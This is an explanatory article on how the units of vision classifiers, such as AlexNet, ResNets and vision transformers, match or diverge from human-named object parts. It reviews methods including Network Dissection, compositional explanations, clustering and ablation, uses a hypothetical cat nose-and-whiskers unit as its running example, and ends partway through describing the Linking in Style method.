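# Where the features learned by vision classifiers differ from human parts and categories

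## What it means for a network's features to differ from human parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "ski resort". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers who examine a trained network often find that pieces of it respond to things they can name, such as a wheel or a dog's ear. They also find pieces that respond to two nameable things at once, to half of one, or to something that has no name. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, investigate how far these patterns differ from the parts people divide a cat or a car into, and when the difference matters.

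### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most of the evidence about parts comes from convolutional networks, which pass this grid through a stack of layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high, that slides across the grid. At every position it multiplies the numbers under it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a new grid, the filter's *activation map*, with high values where the local pattern fits the weights. Each filter is one *unit* of the network.

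The next layer takes all these maps as input, so its units respond to combinations of the earlier patterns, over a wider area of the photograph. This area, the unit's receptive field, grows with depth. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) point out in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* that in AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, the receptive field of a fifth-layer unit covers most of the object. After the last convolutional layer, a few further layers combine the maps into one probability per label. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that has thirteen convolutional layers, with 512 units in the last, and outputs probabilities for 365 kinds of scene.

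Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into patches and compute a long list of numbers for each patch. A unit in these models is one position in the list, and its values across the patches again form a map. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) worked with vision models with between 40 thousand and 600 thousand such units in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*.

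Training begins with random weights. For each labelled photograph, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The loss depends on nothing else, so training tends to strengthen whichever detectors lower it most, whether or not they detect a *semantic part*, a region of an object that people recognise and name. For example, if a detector for one patch of nose, whiskers and the fur between them lowers the loss more than a whisker detector does, training will tend to strengthen the patch detector instead.

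Networks still learn some features that people can name. Bau and colleagues did not train their scene classifier to find aeroplanes, but one of its units responds to them, presumably because aeroplanes help to distinguish airfields and hangars from other places. But a cue can be useful without being nameable. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a network that separates sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that defines each class, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and laces. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accidental feature of the dataset, such as the background. The loss does not distinguish between these cues as long as each predicts the label.

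### Four cases in one cat face

The claim that a network doesn't separate the parts of a cat's face (eyes, nose, whiskers and ears) can mean at least four different things.

A unit that responds to the nose and whiskers as a single pattern has a *composite feature*, meaning that it gives one number for what a person would report as two things. This example is hypothetical, and no study seems to document exactly that unit, but similar ones have been documented. Among the AlexNet units that matter most for recognising birds, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found one that covers wing and tail together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the network InceptionV1 whose patterns include the eyes and whiskers of a cat.

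A network may represent eyes and nose separately, but a change to one may still shift the effect or the reading of the other. These are *linked features*, and they are usually linked because the training photographs show the two together. *Linking in Style* (2024) gives an example from a ResNet-50 classifier. In its overview of what the 2,048 units of one layer represent, the regions for snout, ear and head overlap, which is a sign of interdependence according to the paper. Legs and body show no such overlap.

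A third possibility is that the network infers one part from another. If the rim of a cup hides the nose, the later layers may compute the same thing as they would for a visible nose, because eyes and ears predict one. Unlike linkage, this needs no nose feature. An eye unit can respond only to eyes, and a researcher who looks for "nose" in the activations will still find it, since eye activity is good evidence for a nose. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) masked eyes and noses in images to test whether a classifier relates the parts of a face.

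Finally, a unit that responds to the cat's face may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several patterns with no evident relation to each other. The standard example is the InceptionV1 unit that responds to eyes and whiskers, but also to furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that this unit is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. They attribute such mixtures to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Polysemantic units persist in larger models. Dravid and colleagues find that units which recur across independently trained models become more selective as models grow, but these units make up a shrinking share of the total, and the rest stay mixed.

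The cases can overlap. The InceptionV1 unit is polysemantic across its patterns, and one of those patterns, eyes with whiskers, is itself composite. Whether patterns have "no evident relation" is also the observer's judgement. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, report a unit that detects vertical rails, although its best description in the available labels was cradle, bus or fire escape, which seem unrelated. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a harder case, a unit that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They suspect a common stimulus that people are unaware of. One guess is that it is whatever the object stands on.

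*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) offers a less impressionistic way to tell whether a unit detects one composite feature or several unrelated concepts. It takes the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and computes, for each region, how much every unit in the layer below contributed (incoming weight times incoming activation). It then clusters these lists of contributions. A true nose-and-whiskers composite should yield one cluster, because the same inputs drive it each time, and a polysemantic unit should yield several. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer, *DUNE* takes a unit whose most strongly activating images are semantically unrelated and splits it into subunits, one per cluster, whose activations sum exactly to the original. The method assumes that different concepts activate a unit through different inputs, which is plausible but unproven.

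### Both parts, either part, or a sum

Even "a unit for nose and whiskers" is ambiguous, because a unit can combine the two in different ways. Let *n* be 1 if earlier layers have detected a nose and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the same for whiskers. A unit with weights of 1 and bias *b* computes max(0, *n* + *w* + *b*). With *b* = −1.5, its output is positive only when both parts are present, as in a logical AND. With *b* = 0, it computes the sum. A strict OR, which outputs 1 whether one or both parts are present, requires two units in an intermediate layer, with one output subtracted from the other: max(0, *n* + *w*) − max(0, *n* + *w* − 1).

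| Parts present | AND | Sum | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a unit detects cat faces from two parts, one of them the whiskers. Whether it computes the AND, the sum or the OR of the two parts, its activation is highest when both are present. Nearly every photograph of a cat's face shows both, so the images that activate the unit most will look much the same under all three rules. The rules give different results only when one part is missing, so only those images can distinguish them. If the whiskers are hidden, an AND unit doesn't activate, a sum unit's activation halves, and an OR unit's activation stays the same.

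In a real unit, some parts carry more weight than others, each part can be detected more or less strongly, and the position of the parts matters. The car detector that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top, so the same parts in a jumble would not be enough. The same network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, then merges them into units that respond to either, a logical OR that they call "unioning over cases".

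Mu and Andreas search for the formula in AND, OR and NOT over labelled concepts that best matches the region where a unit is active. For one unit in a scene classifier, they get "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". In a sample of 128 units, they judged 69% to have learned a meaningful combination and 31% to be polysemantic. The formula can differ from the rule the unit follows. AND applies pixel by pixel in these formulas, so if annotators mark nose and whiskers on separate pixels, no pixel satisfies "nose AND whiskers". A unit that needs both parts and activates over the whole patch would then be described as "nose OR whiskers". Mu and Andreas also reduce each activation to on or off, so a sum can look like an AND or an OR depending on the threshold.

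### Human parts are conventions too

The list of parts that a network's features are compared with also depends on people's choices. PASCAL-Part, the dataset behind much of the work on parts, marks the parts of objects in photographs and includes a "torso" for several animals. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked two annotators to name the regions where AlexNet units were active, the annotators wrote "belly" and "back". They were naming highlighted patches, so their finer terms may reflect the size of the patches as much as how people think about cows. Still, a unit for "belly" matches a whole part in the annotators' terms but only half of a part in PASCAL-Part. The dataset also contains labels that are viewpoints more than parts, such as the left side of a bus. Before counting, the researchers merged upper and lower arm into "arm" and dropped very small parts such as eyebrows.

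Human parts can also be composites. A head includes eyes, ears, a nose and more, so a feature isn't odd just because it combines parts. PASCAL-Part gives cows a "muzzle", an everyday word for a region that includes the nose and mouth, and a cat's whiskers grow on its muzzle. The nose-and-whiskers unit might therefore be a rather good muzzle detector, even though it fails as a nose detector. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and allows that human concepts may be no more than social conventions. A mismatch between a unit and a list of parts therefore shows, at first, only that the network and the list divide objects differently.

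### Three verdicts, and the chance that the tool made the grouping

A network's grouping can be judged in three distinct ways. It is *mistaken* if it causes errors in conditions where the network should work. It is *efficient* if it saves capacity with little loss of performance on the task. It is *unlike* human categories if it works but matches none that people use.

Freiesleben repeats a well-known example of a mistaken grouping, a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An efficient grouping would be a single unit for nose and whiskers in a network that processes only unobstructed, front-on images of cats. Separate units would have almost the same value, so one is enough. As an example of a grouping unlike human ones, Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to fine detail on one side of their field and smooth areas on the other. These seem to help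 find the edges of objects against a blurred background. No ordinary word covers what they detect, but that doesn't make the grouping mistaken. A grouping can be both efficient and unlike human ones. A unit that requires both nose and whiskers is efficient on portraits but may be mistaken in a veterinary clinic, where half the cats wear plastic collars that can hide their whiskers.

Before treating a grouping as the network's own, we should consider whether it comes from the measuring tool. The choice of labels can cause this. When Mu and Andreas allowed only single labels, the best match for one unit was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, makes the general point that the best explanation from a limited list may still be false, because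 the true one may not be on the list. He adds that the same region usually fits several meanings, so a unit may be tracking a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. A longer list is more likely to include the true explanation, but it does little to separate meanings that fit the same region. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents a method that lets users add and remove concepts and picks the level of detail that best fits each unit, which shows how much the explanation depends on the vocabulary.

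Low resolution can also make separate parts look merged. Deep activation maps are much coarser than the photograph, and Bau and colleagues enlarge them by interpolation before comparing them with labelled regions. If nose and whiskers fall within one cell of the coarse map, a unit that responds to the nose alone will appear to cover both. The search for formulas adds uncertainty because Mu and Andreas keep only the ten best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this type of search doesn't guarantee finding the best formula.

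Freiesleben proposes two conditions that a part of a model must meet to count as representing a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must eliminate or change the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if, without it, the network can no longer solve problems that it solved before. He treats both conditions as matters of degree.

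In the cat example, an AND unit, which responds only when a nose and whiskers appear together, fails the coactivation condition for "nose" because it stays inactive when a nose appears alone, but it passes for the combination. An eye unit may also pass for "nose" on ordinary photographs, where eyes and noses usually appear together, so coactivation alone is weak evidence. The second condition is also difficult to apply. If several units respond to whiskers, removing one may change very little even if the network uses whiskers. Freiesleben's definition allows for this because a "part" of a model can be a combination of units, but researchers still have to find the right combination before switching it off.

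## Matching units to labelled parts

A direct test of Freiesleben's coactivation condition is to run a network on photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects, and see which units are active on which outlines. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this at length for AlexNet and more briefly for VGG16, a deeper convolutional network with 16 layers. Both networks are now mostly of historical interest, and the exact counts shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models, but the measurement problems that came up are more general.

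### Turning units into part detectors

After merging some labels and dropping others, the researchers had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, such as a cat's ear, a cow's muzzle and a bicycle's saddle. Their AlexNet had been trained first to classify photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, and then to detect objects in a smaller dataset. To treat a unit as a part detector, they counted every local peak in its activation map as a detection of the part. The unit's receptive field gave the location and the height of the peak gave the confidence. A detection was correct if its box overlapped an annotator's box for the part by at least 0.4, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers then computed average precision, which is high when a detector finds most instances of a part and ranks few false alarms above them.

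With raw receptive fields as the predicted boxes, the best fifth-layer unit for each part reached an average precision of only 6.1 out of 100 (the mean over all parts), because the receptive fields are square and cover most of the object. So for each pair of unit and part, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts a better box from the position of the peak activation and the nine activations at and around it. This box regression raised the mean to 19.0.

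The regression also makes it hard to notice when a unit responds to a combination of parts. If a unit responds to nose and whiskers as one pattern, its peak lies at a roughly fixed distance from each, so one regression can shift and shrink the box to fit the nose and another can fit it to the whiskers. The unit would then count as a good detector of each part, even if it doesn't respond to either alone.

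Several units may also respond to different appearances of the same part. The researchers searched for the best combination with a genetic algorithm, which started with 200 random selections of units, favoured and recombined those with the highest average precision, made small random changes, and repeated this for 100 generations. The mean average precision rose to 24.2. Choosing the same number of units by their individual scores gave only 18.8, apparently because the best units often capture the same view of a part.

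The researchers also made the task easier for the network by cropping the photographs to the object and testing on images the network had trained on. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a detector with an average precision above 30. The number rises to 71 if we ignore false alarms and count every part for which a combination finds more than half of the instances. For many parts, then, some units respond to the part but also to many other things.

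For cats, the best fifth-layer combinations scored 59.1 for heads, 20.3 for ears and 5.6 for eyes. In the second layer, the score was higher for eyes (12.0) and much lower for heads (21.2). We would expect this if later layers combine the eyes into larger patterns of the face. But later activation maps are also coarser, which makes small parts harder to locate, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these scores.

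Across all parts, size and average precision had a correlation of 0.7, though some fairly small parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, still had high average precision. The training task also affected average precision. An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes reached a mean of 18.1 in its last convolutional layer, compared with 24.2 for the one trained to detect objects. VGG16, also trained for detection, reached 26.1.

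### What people see in a unit's strongest images

Comparing units with outlined parts can only reveal responses to parts that somebody has outlined. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore used annotators to find out what else the units respond to. For each of the 256 fifth-layer units and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. If the regions covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images, the annotator named it and classed it as a semantic part, background or something else. Two expert annotators divided the classes between them. On the classes they both annotated, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

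To test which units matter for recognition, the researchers set one unit's map to zero at a time and measured the average fall in the network's score for the correct class. They called a unit *discriminative* for that class if the fall exceeded two standard deviations of the falls across all units. About nine units per class met this condition. That count means little, since a bell curve centred on zero would put about six of 256 units above the threshold. The effect of removing units together is better evidence. With all units working, the average score was 69.2. Removing the nine or so discriminative units lowered it by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

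| What the unit responds to, within one object class | All 256 units | Discriminative units |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Another nameable pattern | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing nameable | 78% | 18% |

(The columns fall short of 100%, perhaps because annotators could also answer "not sure".)

Composites fall in the third row, which covers colours and textures, pieces of a part, assemblies of several parts, and patches that straddle a part and the background. Among the discriminative units, this row consists mostly of pieces and assemblies, including the bird unit that covers both wing and tail. Nameable parts are far more common among discriminative units than among units in general, but pieces and assemblies are nearly as common. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 30% are composites, because the row counts them together with fragments.

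The naming test was lenient because the annotators saw only the ten strongest images per class. They judged that 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts had a unit, compared with 34 by average precision, which also counts weaker activations and false alarms. But the test was also strict, because a unit whose pattern has no everyday name would probably end up in the last row, even if the pattern was very consistent.

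The annotators also judged one object class at a time, so the unit that responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws looks like an ordinary part detector within each class. Its mix of parts shows only when someone compares the annotators' answers across classes.

In a last experiment, instead of removing units from the network, the researchers blacked out every pixel of one part in the photographs and measured the fall in the score for the correct class. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, windows for buses, and heads for cats. The torso mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest this is because many photographs of pets are close-ups that leave out the body, and because dogs' torsos vary more between breeds than horses' torsos do. A blacked-out part keeps its outline, so the network may still have used its shape.

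They found a correlation of 0.65 between how much the score falls when a part is blacked out and how well the units detect that part, measured by average precision. They take this as support for the idea that the network learns the parts it needs. However, part size could explain most of the relationship, because larger parts are easier to detect and blacking them out removes more of the picture. Size correlates at 0.87 with the fall in score and at 0.7 with average precision. Holding size constant, using the standard formula for partial correlation, reduces the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.1.

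### How an overlap score can hide a composite

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the annotator with a calculation that anyone can repeat on any convolutional network. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including 234 kinds of part as well as objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

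For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge its activation maps to the size of the photographs and mark every pixel above that level. Let *M* be the set of marked pixels in the whole dataset and *L* the set of pixels with a given label. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

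overlap = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied the same ratio to boxes, but the two thresholds aren't comparable. Their threshold of 0.4 applied to a single detection after a regression had adjusted its box. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its overlap across the dataset exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar, since *M* and *L* need to share only about 8% of their pixels if they are equally large. Scores are low partly because of the activation cut-off. A unit marked on 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of them.

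If a unit passes the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring concept. For example, a unit might be active on exactly the 400 pixels that make up a cat's nose (100 pixels) and whisker area (300 pixels).

| Label | Pixels with the label | Pixels shared with the unit | Pixels in at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Whiskers | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0.75 |
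| Nose OR whiskers | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Nose AND whiskers | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

If each unit gets only one label, this unit is labelled a "whiskers" detector, the same label as a unit that responds only to whiskers. The label omits the nose, even though the unit's nose score is six times the threshold. If the dataset had no label for whiskers, the same unit would be labelled a "nose" detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may detect several concepts, and that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score poorly.

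Keeping every label above the threshold would bring back the nose, but it wouldn't show whether the unit responds to the two parts together. Suppose we have two photographs of the same cat. One unit is active on the nose and whiskers in the first photograph and inactive in the second. Another unit is active only on the nose in the first and only on the whiskers in the second. Both units have 400 active pixels in total, 100 on noses and 300 on whiskers, so they get identical scores for both labels (0.2 and about 0.43). The first unit might be a composite, while the second clearly responds to the parts separately. Adding up pixels over the dataset hides this difference, so a researcher has to check the overlap image by image.

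Human raters would probably miss the problem too. Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted patches per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people had found interpretable in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. But a rater could correctly accept "whiskers" for patches that show whiskers and a nose, because the question was whether the phrase described the patches, not whether it left out part of what the unit responds to.

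### Labels made of AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas search for labels like the one in the third row of the table above. On the hypothetical unit, their method would replace "whiskers" with "nose OR whiskers" and raise the score from 0.75 to 1. On real units the gain is smaller. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean overlap rose from 0.059 with the best single label to 0.099 with the best formula of up to ten concepts. For the sports-field unit with the single label "bullring", the overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten.

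Their inspection of 128 units also shows how often the available words are inadequate. Of the 88 units that seemed to have learned something meaningful, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated, although the image regions share a visible pattern, as with the vertical-rails unit. The remaining ten respond to a narrower version of a labelled concept. A reader who saw only the formulas might therefore have called about a third of the meaningful units polysemantic.

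Longer formulas fit better partly because they have more freedom. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* points out that with no limit on length, the best achievable overlap would approach 1. Suppose a formula covers *I* of a unit's *N* active pixels and *E* inactive ones, so that its overlap is *I*/(*N* + *E*). Adding "OR *c*", where the concept *c* covers *i* more active pixels and *e* more inactive ones, changes the overlap to (*I* + *i*)/(*N* + *E* + *e*), which is higher whenever *i*/*e* is greater than the old overlap. At the mean single-label score of 0.059, a concept that adds only six active pixels for every hundred inactive ones still raises the overlap.

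An unrelated concept is unlikely to pass, because the unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels and the concept would on average add about half a match per hundred misses. But a rare concept can pass by luck, and scene labels in Broden have on average only 38 images each. A concept can also pass because it tends to appear next to whatever the unit really responds to. If cat photographs often include a sofa, "sofa" may enter the formula because coarse activation maps spill over the edge of the cat. Finding the formula on half of the photographs and scoring it on the other half would be a sensible precaution. The mean of 0.099 at ten concepts suggests that most units are still far from the point where a formula fits anything, and that much of their behaviour remains unexplained.

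Some clauses in a formula may have no evidence behind them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* gives the example of "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader would conclude that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none, so the clause only ever applied to flowers. Similarly, "whiskers AND NOT dog" would suggest a unit that distinguishes cats' whiskers from dogs', even if the dataset had no labelled dog whiskers.

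The paper also measures how often the usual search misses the best formula. With Broden's overlapping labels, it did so for 9% of the units tested in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, another convolutional network. But finding the best formula improved the overlap very little. For the ResNet units where the two searches disagreed, the mean rose from 0.073 to 0.077. I think the bigger problem is that two formulas with different meanings can fit a unit almost equally well.

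A formula that fits a unit's activations may not describe anything the network uses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, criticises Mu and Andreas for not checking whether their formulas do. Mu and Andreas do offer some indirect evidence. In the scene network, predictions were more often correct when well-explained units were active, though the correlation was modest (0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (−0.60), because the units that were easiest to describe relied on crude cues such as single words.

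Newer work depends less on a fixed list of outlines. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses a segmentation model to outline whatever concepts the user names. A researcher who suspects a nose-and-whiskers unit could ask for "muzzle" without hiring annotators. However, the segmentation model's mistakes affect the label. If it draws the muzzle too large, a nose unit will look like a worse match than it is, and a composite unit will look like a better one.

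### Parts in groups of units

All these methods look for a part in one unit or a small set of units. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) instead looked for each part in a pattern of activity across a whole layer. At each position in a photograph, a layer of VGG16 gives one activation per unit. They treated this list of activations as a point in space, collected points from many photographs of one kind of vehicle, and used a standard clustering algorithm to group nearby points into clusters they call *visual concepts*. At the layer they used most, they found 176 visual concepts for cars and 257 for motorbikes.

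The clusters, called visual concepts, detected parts better than single units did. Across 35 car parts, the best visual concept for each part had a mean average precision of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for the best unit. The researchers roughly estimated that 70% of the visual concepts group patches that look alike, compared with 30% of the units.

Most visual concepts matched between one and four labelled parts. Wang and colleagues explain that parts that share a visual concept usually look similar. For example, one concept covers both the side and front windows of cars. This differs from grouping nose and whiskers, which look nothing alike but sit side by side. The window concept may simply be a concept of windows, with the distinction between side and front made only in the list of labels.

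This study also contains groupings of neighbours, but some of them are in the labels. The researchers wanted each label to represent one visual pattern, so their list of car parts includes "side mirror and side window and wind shield" and "front bumper and ground". People apparently group neighbours too when they describe what a patch of a car looks like instead of what a car consists of. A network that matched one of these labels perfectly would seem to mix up parts if judged by PASCAL-Part's labels.

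Single units still match nameable concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, so later layers could undo it exactly and keep the network's performance the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. Clusters fitted to the data can match concepts even better than units do. But the researcher chooses how many groups the clustering algorithm produces, before a later step merges some of them, so the exact boundaries of a visual concept partly reflect that choice.

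In vision transformers, some of the apparent merging of parts, at least at the borders, comes from how the image is divided and is unrelated to what is useful to the network. The patches form a fixed grid, so one patch may contain both the edge of the nose and the roots of the whiskers. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) has to allow for this when testing how well vision-language models identify 194 kinds of object part from individual patches. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) measured the effect in DINO, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. Among more than 26,000 patches, those that straddled a boundary between parts gave less clear-cut features, and the algorithm that sorts patches into parts assigned them with less confidence. When they first divided the image along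 visible edges and then averaged the features within each region, Rawlekar and Gupta recovered parts more accurately without retraining the network.

A network's design can also lead it to form part-like groupings. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026) describes a transformer in which patches exchange information through a few slots called registers. After training without part labels, each register covers a region that resembles an object part. On five segmentation benchmarks, the overlap with human outlines was on average 12 percentage points higher than for the best competing methods. The paper calls these regions "proto-semantic", which seems fair, since they resemble human parts but don't always coincide with them.

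### Labelling units without outlines

Researchers increasingly label the units of large models without using outlines. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that gives similar lists of numbers to a picture and to a text describing it. For each unit, they collect the images that activate it most (30 are enough for a stable result), crop each to the region responsible for the activation, and average CLIP's numbers for the crops. They then compare this average with CLIP's numbers for each candidate label. If no label fits better than an empty text, they leave the unit unlabelled, and a person can inspect it.

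Units that match no labelled part are often worth examining. Dreyer and colleagues listed the features they expected a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to use for recognising an ox, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some units that mattered for "ox" matched nothing on the list and instead responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and the network ranked "ox" among its five most likely labels for more than half of them. The separate features combined to produce a wrong answer because they had occurred together in training.

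They also compared two versions of the same network and found a grouping that no list of parts would have predicted. The version with less training uses one mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. The version with longer training has a feature specific to the dog. Both features are sensible ways to recognise a Komondor, but only the second matches how people separate dogs from mops.

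Dreyer and colleagues score each unit for clarity, which is the average similarity between its crops, and for polysemanticity, which is high when the crops fall into two dissimilar groups. Both scores agreed fairly well with human ratings. In their comparison, ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers, and narrow networks such as ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units. Neither score would detect a unit that merges two things that always appear side by side, such as a cat's nose and whiskers. Its crops would all show the same region of the face, so the unit would count as clear and not polysemantic, and CLIP might well label it "cat nose".

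Other recent labelling methods also discard location. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine labels for units, first reduces each activation map of a convolutional network to one number per image. These numbers are enough to identify a unit that responds to cats, but two units that respond to different parts of the same face could produce nearly identical numbers.

A researcher who labels some units correctly may still miss other parts of the network that respond to the same concept. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG16 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and found units for irrelevant cues such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on ordinary test images improved slightly, but when they added a red tint to images without melanoma, accuracy on them still fell by more than 20%. Presumably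 other units, which the search had labelled differently or not at all, also carried information about redness. Retraining on images with artificial versions of these cues made the network much less sensitive to them.

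## Changing units and training to see what the groupings do

A unit can match a labelled part closely and still contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, for instance because the later layers give its output very little weight. Overlap scores can't show this, since they only compare the unit with the photograph. To check Freiesleben's second condition, functional role, researchers have to switch a unit off, turn it up, or train the network differently, and measure the effect on the output.

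### Switching units off

The simplest of these changes is to switch units off, which is called *ablation*. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this in AlexNet, and Bau and colleagues did it in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier. Bau and colleagues forced one unit at a time to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well the network could still distinguish one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing scores 50% on this test. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal lowered the score most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units in groups.

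| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore relies mostly on twenty units to recognise a ski resort, and removing them hardly affects its recognition of other scenes. The pattern holds across the 365 scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so they didn't just pick units that happened to matter for the test photographs.

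Ablation shows that the network depends on a unit, but not which part of the unit's pattern matters. In a cat classifier, removing a nose-and-whiskers unit and removing a nose unit might lower the score for "cat" by the same amount. To tell the two units apart, a researcher could hide the whiskers in the photographs before removing the unit. Removing a unit that needs both parts would then lower the score no further, because hiding the whiskers has already stopped it from responding, while removing a unit that responds to the nose alone would lower the score as much as before.

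Freiesleben doubts that ablation supports the labels at all. He cites a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing units had little effect on overall performance. The removals lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Up to 37 units in a ResNet match the label "airplane", and he infers that removing all of them would probably only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

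But small losses from single removals don't imply a small loss from removing all 37, because several units may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes the same point about single-unit ablation, citing work by Amjad and colleagues. In that work, units that respond mainly to one class seemed unimportant when units were removed one at a time but beneficial when they were removed cumulatively.

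The ski resort figures also show that removing a few units together can do great damage. However, Bau and colleagues chose those units for their importance and looked at their labels afterwards. Freiesleben's challenge is instead to remove all the units with one label and see whether the network loses that concept and little else. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit that favours one class sometimes hurts a different class. Redundancy can explain why a loss is small, but not why it falls on an unexpected class.

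Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that unit present. A large drop in performance shows that this network relies on the unit, but another network might do the same task without any unit like it.

### Redrawing an animal after changing one unit

Ablation measures how a unit affects accuracy but doesn't show what the unit represents. *Linking in Style* presents a way to picture this by connecting a classifier to an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, which draws a picture from a list of numbers called a style code. The researchers generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, ran them through a ResNet-50, and recorded the 2,048 activations in the layer just before the output. They fitted a linear regression that predicts an image's style code from its activations. Given the activations for a generated dog, the regression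 returns a code from which the generator draws nearly the same dog.

To examine one unit, the researchers raise or lower its activation, keep the other 2,047 fixed, convert the activations into a style code and generate the picture again. Because the regression is linear, raising unit *j* by *δ* always adds *δ* × *a<sub>j</sub>* to the style code, where *a<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed list of numbers for that unit. Each unit therefore corresponds to one direction of change in the generator's style code, whichever dog they start from.

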